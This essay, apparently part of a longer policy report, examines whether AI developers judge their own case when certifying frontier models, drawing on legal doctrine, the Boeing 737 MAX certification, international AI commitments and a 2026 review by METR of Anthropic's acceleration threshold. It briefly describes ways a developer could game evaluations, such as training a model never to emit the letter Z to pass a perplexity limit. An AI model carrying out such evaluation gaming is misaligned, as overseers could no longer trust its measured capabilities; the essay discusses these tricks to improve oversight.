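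The gap between GPT-4o and o3 supports Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning, and outsiders had raised similar objections before he did. But Anthropic has a stake too, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes different measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Each company has proposed measures it already collects.

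None of this shows that OpenAI was trying to rig anything. Publishing the scores helped its competitors, as Pachocki acknowledged, and OpenAI's pretraining has sped up so much that a limit would soon bind it too. He also listed the difficulty of comparing companies as one of the proposal's weaknesses. The proposal is still general. The companies would come much closer to judging their own case when they chose a number, because each would know its own score and have a fair idea of the others', so setting the limit at 0.75 would amount to deciding which of them had to stop.

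Companies would have less idea whom they were favouring if they agreed on the scoring method and the rule for setting the limit before anyone chose the text for the test or scored a model on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for scoring every company's models.

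A judge would still be necessary, and the proposal doesn't say who that would be. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite, so it would look weak and pass any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but would find it harder to tell whether an unusual way of splitting text into tokens was a trick or just good engineering.

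### Advice, a vote or a veto

The companies' best reply, and a strong one, is that only people who build these systems know enough to write usable thresholds. An official who had never trained a model could easily write a limit that was meaningless or that developers could quickly get around. Relatedly, Hassabis expects most of the body's funding to come from industry because it will need to attract first-rate engineers and pay for a great deal of computing.

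The perplexity episode suggests that the companies' advantage is narrower than they tend to imply. Outsiders found the problem with tokens within a day. They had lacked OpenAI's scores, which OpenAI could hand over without getting a say in the limit.

Engineers' expertise therefore supports giving them a strong right to advise, preferably with a duty to disclose the data behind their advice. It also gives some support to letting them vote, because colleagues tend to listen more closely to someone who has a vote, much as governments hope the other judges will listen to a judge ad hoc. But setting a threshold also means deciding how much risk the public should bear for the sake of better models. Engineers have no special knowledge of that, so giving them a few seats would be easier to defend than giving them a majority.

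Developers' expertise does not justify giving them a veto over the standards, because a veto only makes a difference when everyone else has heard the experts and still disagrees. A developer might get a veto anyway, since a voluntary scheme can't bind a company that refuses to join, but that veto would come from its bargaining power.

A standards body can also hire experts and require them to give up their stake in the outcome. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes how this happened in accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for 25 years it was "a club". The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control.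 Since 2009 a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

Gadinis would like something similar for AI, and it answers Gomez better than the three companies' plan does. But it would be harder to staff, because accounting changes slowly, while an engineer who leaves a frontier developer may be out of date within a year and would have to sell valuable shares to have no stake in the company. Cutting ties with industry also did not make the accountants fully independent. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments whose banks were in trouble, the board hurriedly changed a standard so that banks could avoid reporting some of their losses.

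## When is judging one's own case unavoidable or worth its cost?

In 2008, the accountants who had cut their ties with industry still gave in to governments whose banks were in trouble. Removing one interested party can leave another with more influence. It can also be expensive and mean losing knowledge. Problems like these are the basis for the fullest modern attack on the rule against judging one's own case, by the Harvard law professor Vermeule, who calls the rule a misleading "half-truth".

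### More exception than rule

American public law lets people judge their own cases in so many places that Vermeule compares the principle against it to a house made mostly of doors. A Supreme Court justice accused of bias decides alone whether to stand aside, and nobody can review the decision. Each house of Congress rules on its own members' elections. Many agencies investigate a company, prosecute it and judge it, under rules they wrote themselves. The ban on killing also has exceptions, such as self-defence, but they are few and clear.

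A defender could narrow the rule to judges who are named parties or have money at stake, but that version might not cover Bonham's Case, the rule's most famous precedent, because the fines presumably went to the College of Physicians' treasury and not to the censors who imposed them. Courts also break even the narrower rule, since federal judges decide lawsuits about the pay of all federal judges.

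His list proves less than it seems to, because lawmakers may tolerate conflicts of interest that they shouldn't, and the Supreme Court did stop the Ohio mayors. His practical conclusion is harder to dispute. Showing that someone has a stake never settles who should decide, because one also has to ask whether anybody without a stake is available and would do the job better overall.

### Someone has to have the last word

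Judging one's own case is sometimes unavoidable because no neutral judge is available. In 1815 Virginia's highest judges denied that the U.S. Supreme Court could overrule them on federal law, and their supporters feared that federal judges would stretch federal power, including their own. Justice Joseph Story answered for the Supreme Court in 1816 that the final decision had to rest somewhere and that whoever held it could abuse it. Giving the final decision to state judges instead would have let them set the limits of their own power.

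Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, makes the argument general. He opposes letting courts strike down laws for violating rights. Supporters of this power say that without it the majority judges its own case. Waldron replies that unless appeals go on forever, some person or institution will have the last word, and will therefore rule on whether its own view is acceptable.

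In other cases an impartial judge is conceivable, but politicians won't create one, or will interfere with it if they do. Vermeule's example is Arizona, where an independent commission draws the boundaries of electoral districts. In 2011 the Republican governor and state senate fired its chair, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. The state's supreme court soon reinstated her, so an independent body can survive such interference if another institution defends it.

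Waldron is right that somebody must decide last, but he uses "own case" in a thin sense that covers a final court upholding its own opinion. Such a court gains little beyond getting its way, whereas Mayor Pugh gained $12. Someone will have to make the final decision on whether an AI model is safe enough to release, but Waldron's argument does not require that person to own shares in the company that built it.

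Waldron himself sees legitimate grounds for concern when the people voting on a question are also those whose interests are at stake, as when white legislators vote for white privilege. He thinks this overlap is rare on questions such as abortion, where men and women take both sides. A company that certifies its own product, however, normally has a stake in the decision it makes.

### The rule of necessity

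Under the courts' rule of necessity, a judge with a stake in a case may hear it if virtually every other available judge has the same stake and nobody could otherwise hear the case. The judges in *Pilla v. American Bar Association* (1976) quoted the usual slogan, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". In *The Rule of Necessity* (2007), Aaron Bayer of the law firm Wiggin and Dana traces the rule to England in 1430. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted it in 1920, when a federal judge objected to paying income tax on his salary. The Court relied on it again in 1980 to hear a challenge to Congress's repeal of judges' pay rises.

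Judges dislike the doctrine of necessity and go to some trouble to avoid it. After a man attempted to bomb the federal courthouse in Chicago, a judge from New York presided over his trial, and judges from a neighbouring circuit heard his appeal. In 1925 all the justices of the Texas Supreme Court belonged to a fraternal society that was suing in their court. They stood aside, and the governor appointed three women to hear the case.

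Courts also watch for people who create the necessity themselves. Some litigants sue every judge in a district and then demand that all of them withdraw. In *Glick v. Edwards* (2015), a federal appeals court let the judges stay on the case. A frontier developer could create a necessity in its own favour by keeping its model secret and then pointing out that only its employees know how to test it. It would have a weak claim to the doctrine, because it could end the necessity by giving outsiders access to the model.

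Vermeule doubts that the rule of necessity is needed at all. If nobody can hear a case fairly, perhaps nobody should hear it, and federal courts often decline cases for weaker reasons. His best defence of the salary cases is that they protect judges from politicians who might cut their pay in revenge. His doubt applies with more force to AI. A judge who sues over her salary is at least asserting a constitutional right, whereas a developer that can't find a fair examiner could simply wait before releasing its model. But waiting does harm if the model would have helped sick people or improved defences against hackers.

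### What impartiality costs

Even where an impartial judge exists, Vermeule argues, four goods may be worth more than impartiality.

The simplest reason to let people judge their own case is that outside judges cost money. Local tennis tournaments often supply referees only for the last rounds, so in earlier matches the players call the balls on their own side of the net. Each has some reason to be fair, because the other can retaliate. But Vermeule expects selfish calls to multiply as the match nears its end and retaliation matters less. An AI developer runs so many tests while building a model that hiring an outsider for each would be far too expensive, though outsiders could still handle the tests that decide whether the model is released. As in the tennis match, two developers that trust each other's results will find it hardest to keep doing so near the end, when both think they are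 close to a decisive lead.

The drawback of the rule that developers mention most is the loss of expertise. People with a stake in a subject have the most reason to learn about it. Medieval English juries consisted of locals who often knew the facts, while modern courts exclude jurors who know too much. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed a Wisconsin board to investigate doctors for misconduct, charge them and then judge them, much as the College's censors had done. It did so partly because a ban on combining these jobs would have invalidated too many procedures that worked well.

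The U.S. Constitution lets Congress set its own pay because its drafters worried about legislators' independence. James Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own salaries, but he also opposed letting the states pay them. Alexander Hamilton warned that "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid". A government that had to approve every AI model could gain similar power over developers, and might delay a model because its maker had refused a military contract or annoyed a minister.

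The last good is what Vermeule calls institutional energy, meaning the motive and ability to act. Some of the drafters wanted to stop presidents from pardoning traitors, who might be the president's own accomplices. Hamilton defended the power because a quick pardon might end a rebellion, and the chance could be lost while the legislature assembled. A developer that discovers criminals using its model to attack hospitals should likewise be able to switch it off without asking a panel. This need for speed supports letting a developer judge its own model dangerous much more than it supports letting the developer judge it safe, because a release can usually wait a week.

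### Three rules of thumb and four questions

Vermeule admits that there is no general answer to how these goods balance, but he offers three rules of thumb. One, marginalism, is to ask what one more safeguard would add to those already in place. At the constitutional convention, Roger Sherman thought public anger would deter legislators so strongly that they would pay themselves too little. If he was right, a further safeguard would have been useless or harmful.

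In *The Risks of Impartiality* (2013), Vermeule calls impartiality "a good to be optimized, not maximized", meaning that it should be balanced against other goods. For example, members of Congress still set their own pay, but since 1992 a change has taken effect only after the next election.

Substitute protections leave the decision with the interested party and guard against abuse in some other way. Each house of Congress may expel its own members, a power that a majority could use to remove its opponents. The drafters required a two-thirds vote for expulsion instead of giving the power to a court.

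For any regime in which somebody judges their own case, these rules suggest four questions:

1. Could anyone with a smaller or an opposite stake decide, and if not, does anyone have to decide now?
2. What already restrains the interested judge, and how much would one more safeguard add?
3. How much money, knowledge, independence or speed would a change of judge cost, and would moving only part of the decision avoid most of that cost?
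4. If the interested judge stays, what else would make a biased decision harder to reach or less harmful?

Whoever answers these questions may also have a stake in the answers. If a developer decides whether outside testing is worth the burden, it will tend to find the burden too great. The questions are also mostly about the quality of decisions, and they largely leave out the other reason for the rule, which is that the loser has no reason to accept an interested judge's verdict. An expert developer might make fewer mistakes than a mediocre outside panel and still be the wrong judge for people in another country, who can't check its work and would bear the harm.

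### Does partiality at the top excuse it lower down?

Story and Waldron were writing about final authority, and their argument is much weaker below that level. The U.S. Supreme Court had to judge its own members' pay, but Ohio could easily have found someone other than Mayor Pugh to try Tumey. American administrative law makes the same distinction. As Vermeule notes, an agency's heads may both order a prosecution and judge it, but at lower levels Congress requires different staff to do the two jobs. So even if no world authority on AI could be neutral, that would not excuse a developer for letting its product managers approve its safety tests.

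Several interested judges may also be better than one. Vermeule considers a system in which Congress and the courts each decide constitutional questions for themselves. He says this would multiply violations of the rule, since each institution would judge its own case. But the number of violations is a poor measure of the danger, and he concedes that such a system might work better if the institutions checked one another.

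In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Fallon (2008) gives Waldron a similar answer. He argues that courts and legislatures should each be able to veto a law that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights, even if courts understand rights no better than legislatures do.

Suppose a developer and an outside panel each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and each wrongly reject 10 percent of safe ones. If either can block a release and their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent of dangerous models will get past both (0.2 × 0.2), but 19 percent of safe ones will be rejected (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Adding the panel is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is far worse than needlessly delaying a safe one. Most of the benefit disappears if the panel relies on the developer's own test results, because the two will then tend to miss the same dangers.

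### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The best-documented test of the expertise argument comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers do much of the certifying. Congress first allowed such delegation in the 1920s. A 2005 rule expanded it by letting a qualified company set up a unit of its own employees to make findings and issue certificates for the FAA. Boeing received this authority in 2009. When members of its unit do this work, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, although Boeing pays them.

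The FAA delegated work to Boeing's engineers because they knew the aircraft best and replacing them with its own staff would have been expensive. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

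The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by its Democratic staff, describes heavy pressure on Boeing to keep up with its European rival, Airbus. Boeing let the MCAS software act on a single sensor and did not tell pilots that it existed. It also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. Nor did Boeing pass on the finding that one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, while federal guidance assumed four.

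The Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained but agreed on the main points. It found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation did not ensure that Boeing's certifying staff were independent enough. The same office had earlier reported that Boeing withheld key information about the software (Claims Journal, 2020).

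These findings support half of the expertise argument. Boeing's staff knew more than the FAA, but giving them the FAA's authority did not mean that their knowledge informed the decision. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that specialist engineers had given warnings and that nobody had listened. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing". More expertise would have helped little while managers at both Boeing and the FAA could ignore it.

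Boeing's most consequential judgment was probably that MCAS did not need a closer look. A party that decides whether its case goes to a judge is already deciding much of the case itself. A frontier developer makes the same kind of judgment when it declares that a new model is only a small update and doesn't need a full evaluation.

Delegation still has something in its favor. The inspector general noted the FAA's historically excellent safety record, and the agency built much of it while delegating. Nobody knows how many flaws Boeing's certifying engineers caught, or whether a larger FAA would have spotted this one. But the crashes count against the common argument that a company's own interest in safety is enough protection. They cost Boeing more than $20 billion, which gave it a strong reason to prevent them, but that cost was distant and uncertain while Boeing faced pressure to deliver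 aircraft every day.

Most of the reforms were substitute protections, in Vermeule's sense. A 2020 law allowed larger penalties and required the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating certain safety assessments. According to HSToday, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included claims of undue pressure on its certifying staff, a trivial sum for a company its size. In 2021 Boeing separated the management of those staff from the design engineers, and in 2022 it gave the certifying staff an ombudsperson.

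An expert panel ordered by Congress reviewed the results, drawing on more than 250 interviews. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), found that these changes had reduced the opportunities for interference. But Boeing could still retaliate against certifying staff through their salaries and furlough order, so Hamilton's warning about paymasters still applied.

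In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and in September 2025 it let the company resume this in alternate weeks. Doing the work itself did not guarantee the FAA's impartiality either. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, during the tests to return the MAX to service, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator trials of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

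Other countries' regulators provided a check that the FAA did not. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the United States did. China was building a competing airliner and Europe is home to Airbus, so neither was disinterested. They were still right to ground the plane, and their stakes made them readier to act on a danger that the FAA was slow to accept.

### Who has a stake in a verdict on AI?

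Everyone who might judge a frontier model has some interest in the answer. The table gives a rough estimate of which way each would lean when deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

| Possible judge | Likely lean | Size and kind of stake |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Pass | Very large. A failure delays income and may lose customers to a rival |
| A rival developer | Fail | Large. It gains time and customers |
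| The developer's home government | Pass | Large, in growth and military strength, though its own citizens share the risk |
| A competing power's government | Fail | Large, for the same reasons reversed |
| An evaluator whom the developer pays | Pass | Small in money, but perhaps a big share of the evaluator's income |
| Campaigners against AI risk | Fail | Mostly conviction and reputation, with some effect on donations |

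These leanings depend on the question. A rival developer would like this model to fail, but the rival will have to pass the same test next year, so it may side with its competitor on where to set the threshold. A competing power may change sides for the same reason.

The pressure a financial stake creates also depends on who holds it. Mayor Pugh's $12 would not have tempted a rich man. Suppose a model would earn its developer $500 million a month, and an outside evaluator has a $2 million contract to test it. The contract is far smaller, but if it pays half of the evaluator's staff, the evaluator's director may feel more pressure than a salaried tester who works for the developer and owns no shares in it.

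Campaigners have the smallest financial interest of the six, but that doesn't make them neutral. The House of Lords disqualified Lord Hoffmann because he helped run a charity tied to one side of the case, even though the charity didn't pay him. A group that has warned for years about dangerous models would find it awkward to announce that the newest one is harmless. If it makes a mistake, it will probably block a safe model, which would hurt the patients or small businesses that would have used it.

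The rule of necessity applies only when every available judge has the same interest. Developers could try to invoke it here, since everyone on the list has a stake, but those stakes differ in size and often point in opposite directions. A regime can therefore choose judges whose biases offset each other. A panel of the developer, its home government and an evaluator the developer pays would not achieve this, because all three lean towards a pass.

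Judged by Vermeule's questions, a developer has a good claim to run most of the tests on its model, since it knows the model and outsiders would be slow and expensive. It has an even better claim to stop the model without permission. Its claim to give the final approval is weak, because people with smaller or opposite stakes can make that decision, and the developer can teach them much of what they need to know.

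## How far do AI companies certify themselves under international commitments?

The main international commitments on AI risk mostly leave the final approval of a model to its developer, even though the developer has only a weak claim to that role. These commitments are the promises companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, a reporting scheme that the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) runs for the G7, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is the only one of the three backed by a law.

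### Seoul and the summits after it

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France.

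Under the commitments, each company is to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and then "assess whether these thresholds have been breached". It should set them with "input from trusted actors", including its home government, but only "as appropriate". If a model reaches a threshold, its developer may continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Companies also promised not to develop or deploy a system at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, but each company decides what counts as sufficient. This promise drew the most attention, as in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

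Governments at Seoul planned to set some of the thresholds themselves. The UK government announced that 27 nations would develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's help with biological or chemical weapons, but they didn't manage it. The joint statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. At New Delhi a year later, the companies' new pledges concerned data on how people use AI and tests in more languages. A few more companies joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to twenty, and each still sets its own thresholds.

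The Seoul commitments also provide no way to settle disputes over compliance. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published details of its safety tests only some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Both sides had an argument, because the commitments call for public transparency but set no deadline for it.

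### The G7's questionnaire

In October 2023 the G7 governments finished a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima process they had begun under Japan's presidency. The code asks developers to identify and reduce risks, using "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", but it contains no thresholds.

The OECD added a reporting framework in February 2025. A company fills in a long questionnaire about how it classifies risks, tests its models and protects them from theft, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Twenty organisations had reported by the time the OECD reviewed the results later that year. The review describes their answers and was not intended to verify them.

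Publishing the answers has some value, because a company that has publicly described a test will find it awkward to drop it quietly, and a false answer could prompt action by consumer-protection authorities in its home country. But a developer could answer every question honestly and in full, state that it has no threshold for stopping, and still be a participant in good standing.

### Europe's code

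The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to show how companies can meet those duties, and published it in July 2025 after taking comments from around a thousand participants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is optional, but the Act binds all six companies.

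The companies did not write the code, but they do write the part most relevant to self-certification, because each signatory commits to specifying its own criteria for acceptable risk and "determining whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The code limits this freedom somewhat by requiring the criteria to include measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which must be above any the model has reached.

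Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they have searched properly and found none or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The developer initially makes that comparison itself, which raises the same concern as Boeing deciding that MCAS did not need a closer look. But it must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

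Europe's arrangement also differs in kind from the other two because the Commission can enforce it through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

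| Role | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima framework | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the threshold | Company, with government input "as appropriate" | Company, if it wants one | Company, within the code's limits |
| Test | Company, with outsiders "as appropriate" | Company, which reports any outside testing | Company and outside evaluators, with exceptions. The AI Office may also test |
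| Certify | Company | Company | Company, in a report to the AI Office |
| Decide disputes | Nobody | Nobody | The Commission, then the Court of Justice |
| Impose remedies | Company | Company | Company, but the Commission can overrule it |

In Europe, a developer is therefore in roughly the same position as the College of Physicians was. It rules first on its own case, and a court can reverse the result. This is a large improvement on the Seoul commitments, provided the AI Office has enough staff and is willing to disagree with a developer that knows far more about the model. The Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market, so the office has less power over a model that a company in California uses only for its own research.

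### Did the companies do what they promised?

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent. Most companies had set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept and no level of capability at which they would pause development.

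A low score is not a breach, because the criteria are stricter than anything the companies signed. But the missing limits are directly relevant to the Seoul promise to say when a risk becomes intolerable, and a framework that sets no point at which a company must stop will be very hard to violate.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) examines earlier, similar promises that sixteen companies made to the American government. It scores each company on the eight promises, using only what the company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero might still guard its weights very well without having disclosed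 how.

The Future of Life Institute had outside experts grade eight AI developers on 35 indicators in December 2025, and none scored above a C+. The institute campaigns for much tighter limits on AI, so it has an interest in harsh grades, though its ranking of the companies broadly agrees with others' rankings.

All of these studies rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders can use public information to identify a company that published nothing, but to check whether a published finding was right, someone has to see the evidence behind it, as happened in the autumn of 2026.

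### Anthropic judges its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The worry is that a company whose models help build their successors might go from a manageable model to a dangerous one before outsiders notice. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI's automation of the research, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, is the cause.

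Anthropic applied this test in a 186-page risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company still rated the risk "low" but was less sure of that rating because its models had become too capable for its best tests. In the public text, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

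METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. People who had only the public version could see what Anthropic had decided but not how close the decision was.

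METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with far more access than outsiders usually get, and published their findings on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

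Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a wide range of estimates behind "about twice". On a score that combines many benchmarks, METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

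The measured speed-up depends largely on the choice of baseline. If a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the speed-up is 1.9. If someone argues that the baseline should be an earlier period when the score rose by 12 points a year, because that was the fastest sustained rate, the speed-up falls to about 1.6. Brinsa reports that METR's own baseline may include a slow period for Anthropic, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it was.

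The second condition is also ambiguous. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. If the total pace has exactly doubled, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 1). The company has met the threshold if AI must explain most of the doubling, but not if AI must produce a doubling by itself. Anthropic could therefore reach the answer it preferred through a reasonable reading of its own policy, without falsifying any number. Justinian's ban on interpreting the law for oneself would have had more effect here than the ban on judging one's own case.

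According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, Anthropic said on 2 November that current models had not met the threshold but future ones might soon. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

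The policy allows this, and acting on an expectation is cautious. It was also convenient, because Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without accepting that it had been wrong in August, much as a defendant settles a lawsuit without admitting liability. The declaration does not resolve METR's question about the July models.

Anthropic held the evidence throughout: the scores of unreleased models, the training data and the researchers who could explain them. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided what everyone else could read and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic made every ruling, in August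 and twice in November.

The reason for the redactions may be sincere. A neutral judge who feared an AI race would also hesitate to publish information that could speed up research. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But the redacted information is also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic. The company therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold it, and nobody without that commercial interest decided what to redact.

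METR probably still made a difference. Its staff had finished their work four days before the 2 November filing, and Anthropic had to read the reports to redact them. Without METR, the public would still have had little more than "not yet by a factor of 2". But Anthropic was free to disregard METR. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the February edition of the risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding on the same risk. Three months later, Anthropic again rated the risk "low". The UN Appeals Tribunal refused to call the shipping agency's procedure neutral when an independent board could only advise an official with a stake in the outcome, and METR's position was no stronger than the board's.

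### When a company rules against itself

Companies sometimes rule against their own interest, and Anthropic has done so several times in 2026. In the August report, it disclosed that one of its filters against misuse in chemistry and biology had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised an earlier risk rating. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a commentator who is often hard on the company, was grateful that it had published alarming facts it didn't have to, presuming it had not left out the worst ones.

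The example that set a company back the most came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive revealed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had forced it to do so, and he called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. On this point Anthropic did better than Mowshowitz (2026) had expected a month earlier in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, where he read the company's filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own.

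How much the company gave up is debatable. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The delay could still be a real sacrifice, because a company can lose customers when a product is late, even if its smaller-scale research continues and the technology arrives at nearly the same time.

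Anthropic gave up less than it seems by making the threshold declaration, because it did so in a document for investors, who can sue if a company leaves out a risk it knew about. Some of those investors may also have liked the news. Mowshowitz takes AI that improves AI to be the core of Anthropic's business plan. If he is right, the safety warning was also a fairly good advertisement, because Anthropic was telling buyers of its shares that it expects the plan to work.

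Still, a company's rulings against itself are evidence of good faith, and they partly answer the worry about accuracy. Courts have long given extra weight to statements that hurt the person who makes them, since people rarely invent those. But this gives outsiders more reason to trust a company's admissions than its clearances. Suppose a developer faces 100 close calls, and its models crossed the line in 40 of them. It admits 30, persuades itself that the other 10 stayed below the line, and correctly clears the remaining 60. Its admissions are all correct, which will give it an excellent reputation. But 10 of its 70 clearances, or one in seven, are wrong, and those are the cases that could hurt somebody.

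Nobody can say whether Anthropic resembles this developer. In August it considered a speed-up of about 1.97 and judged that it was under two. In November, when an outside group had published or was about to, it reached the opposite conclusion. It may have learned more in the meantime, as its models had certainly improved, but it may also have changed its judgment because someone was watching, and one case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

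The other reason for the rule is that the losing side has no reason to accept an interested judge's verdict. When a developer rules against itself, it is the losing side and has already accepted the verdict. Hardly anyone else needs protection from a company that is too strict with its own model, apart from customers who have to wait. The people with a complaint are those who would be harmed if the company wrongly cleared a model. A health minister in Nairobi who read the public report in August could not see how close the number was or what it was based on. It was to Sir Thomas More's credit that he ruled against his son-in-law, but that gave the next person to sue a member of his family no better reason to want him as judge.

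Anthropic set the higher standard for its next model, found that it fell short and imposed the delay on itself. It will also decide when the model is ready to train. Anthropic would benefit from deciding that it is ready, since the alternative is to wait another month. Outsiders can't tell from its restraint in November whether its security and alignment will be good enough in January.

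## Are the leading governments impartial judges of AI risk?

The obvious alternative to a developer judging its own models is for its government to judge them. The government can put pressure on the company in ways METR can't, and it answers to some of the people a dangerous model would hurt. But it also taxes the company's profits, buys models for its armed forces and wants to stay ahead of other countries. How these interests affect its judgment depends on whose model it is judging.

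### Its own companies, a rival's and other countries' access

Revenue, military use and rivalry with other states all give a leading government reasons to approve an AI model built in its own country. Its own exposure to the harm the model could cause gives it a reason to reject the model, but a weaker one than one might expect.

Suppose a release is worth $10 billion to the United States and nothing to anyone else, and its expected harm (the cost of a disaster times its probability) is $30 billion worldwide. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if the harm falls evenly, their share is about $1.2 billion. An honest official who counted only American interests would approve the release, although it would leave the world $20 billion worse off. The official would approve the release even if Americans bore a quarter of the harm, or $7.5 billion.

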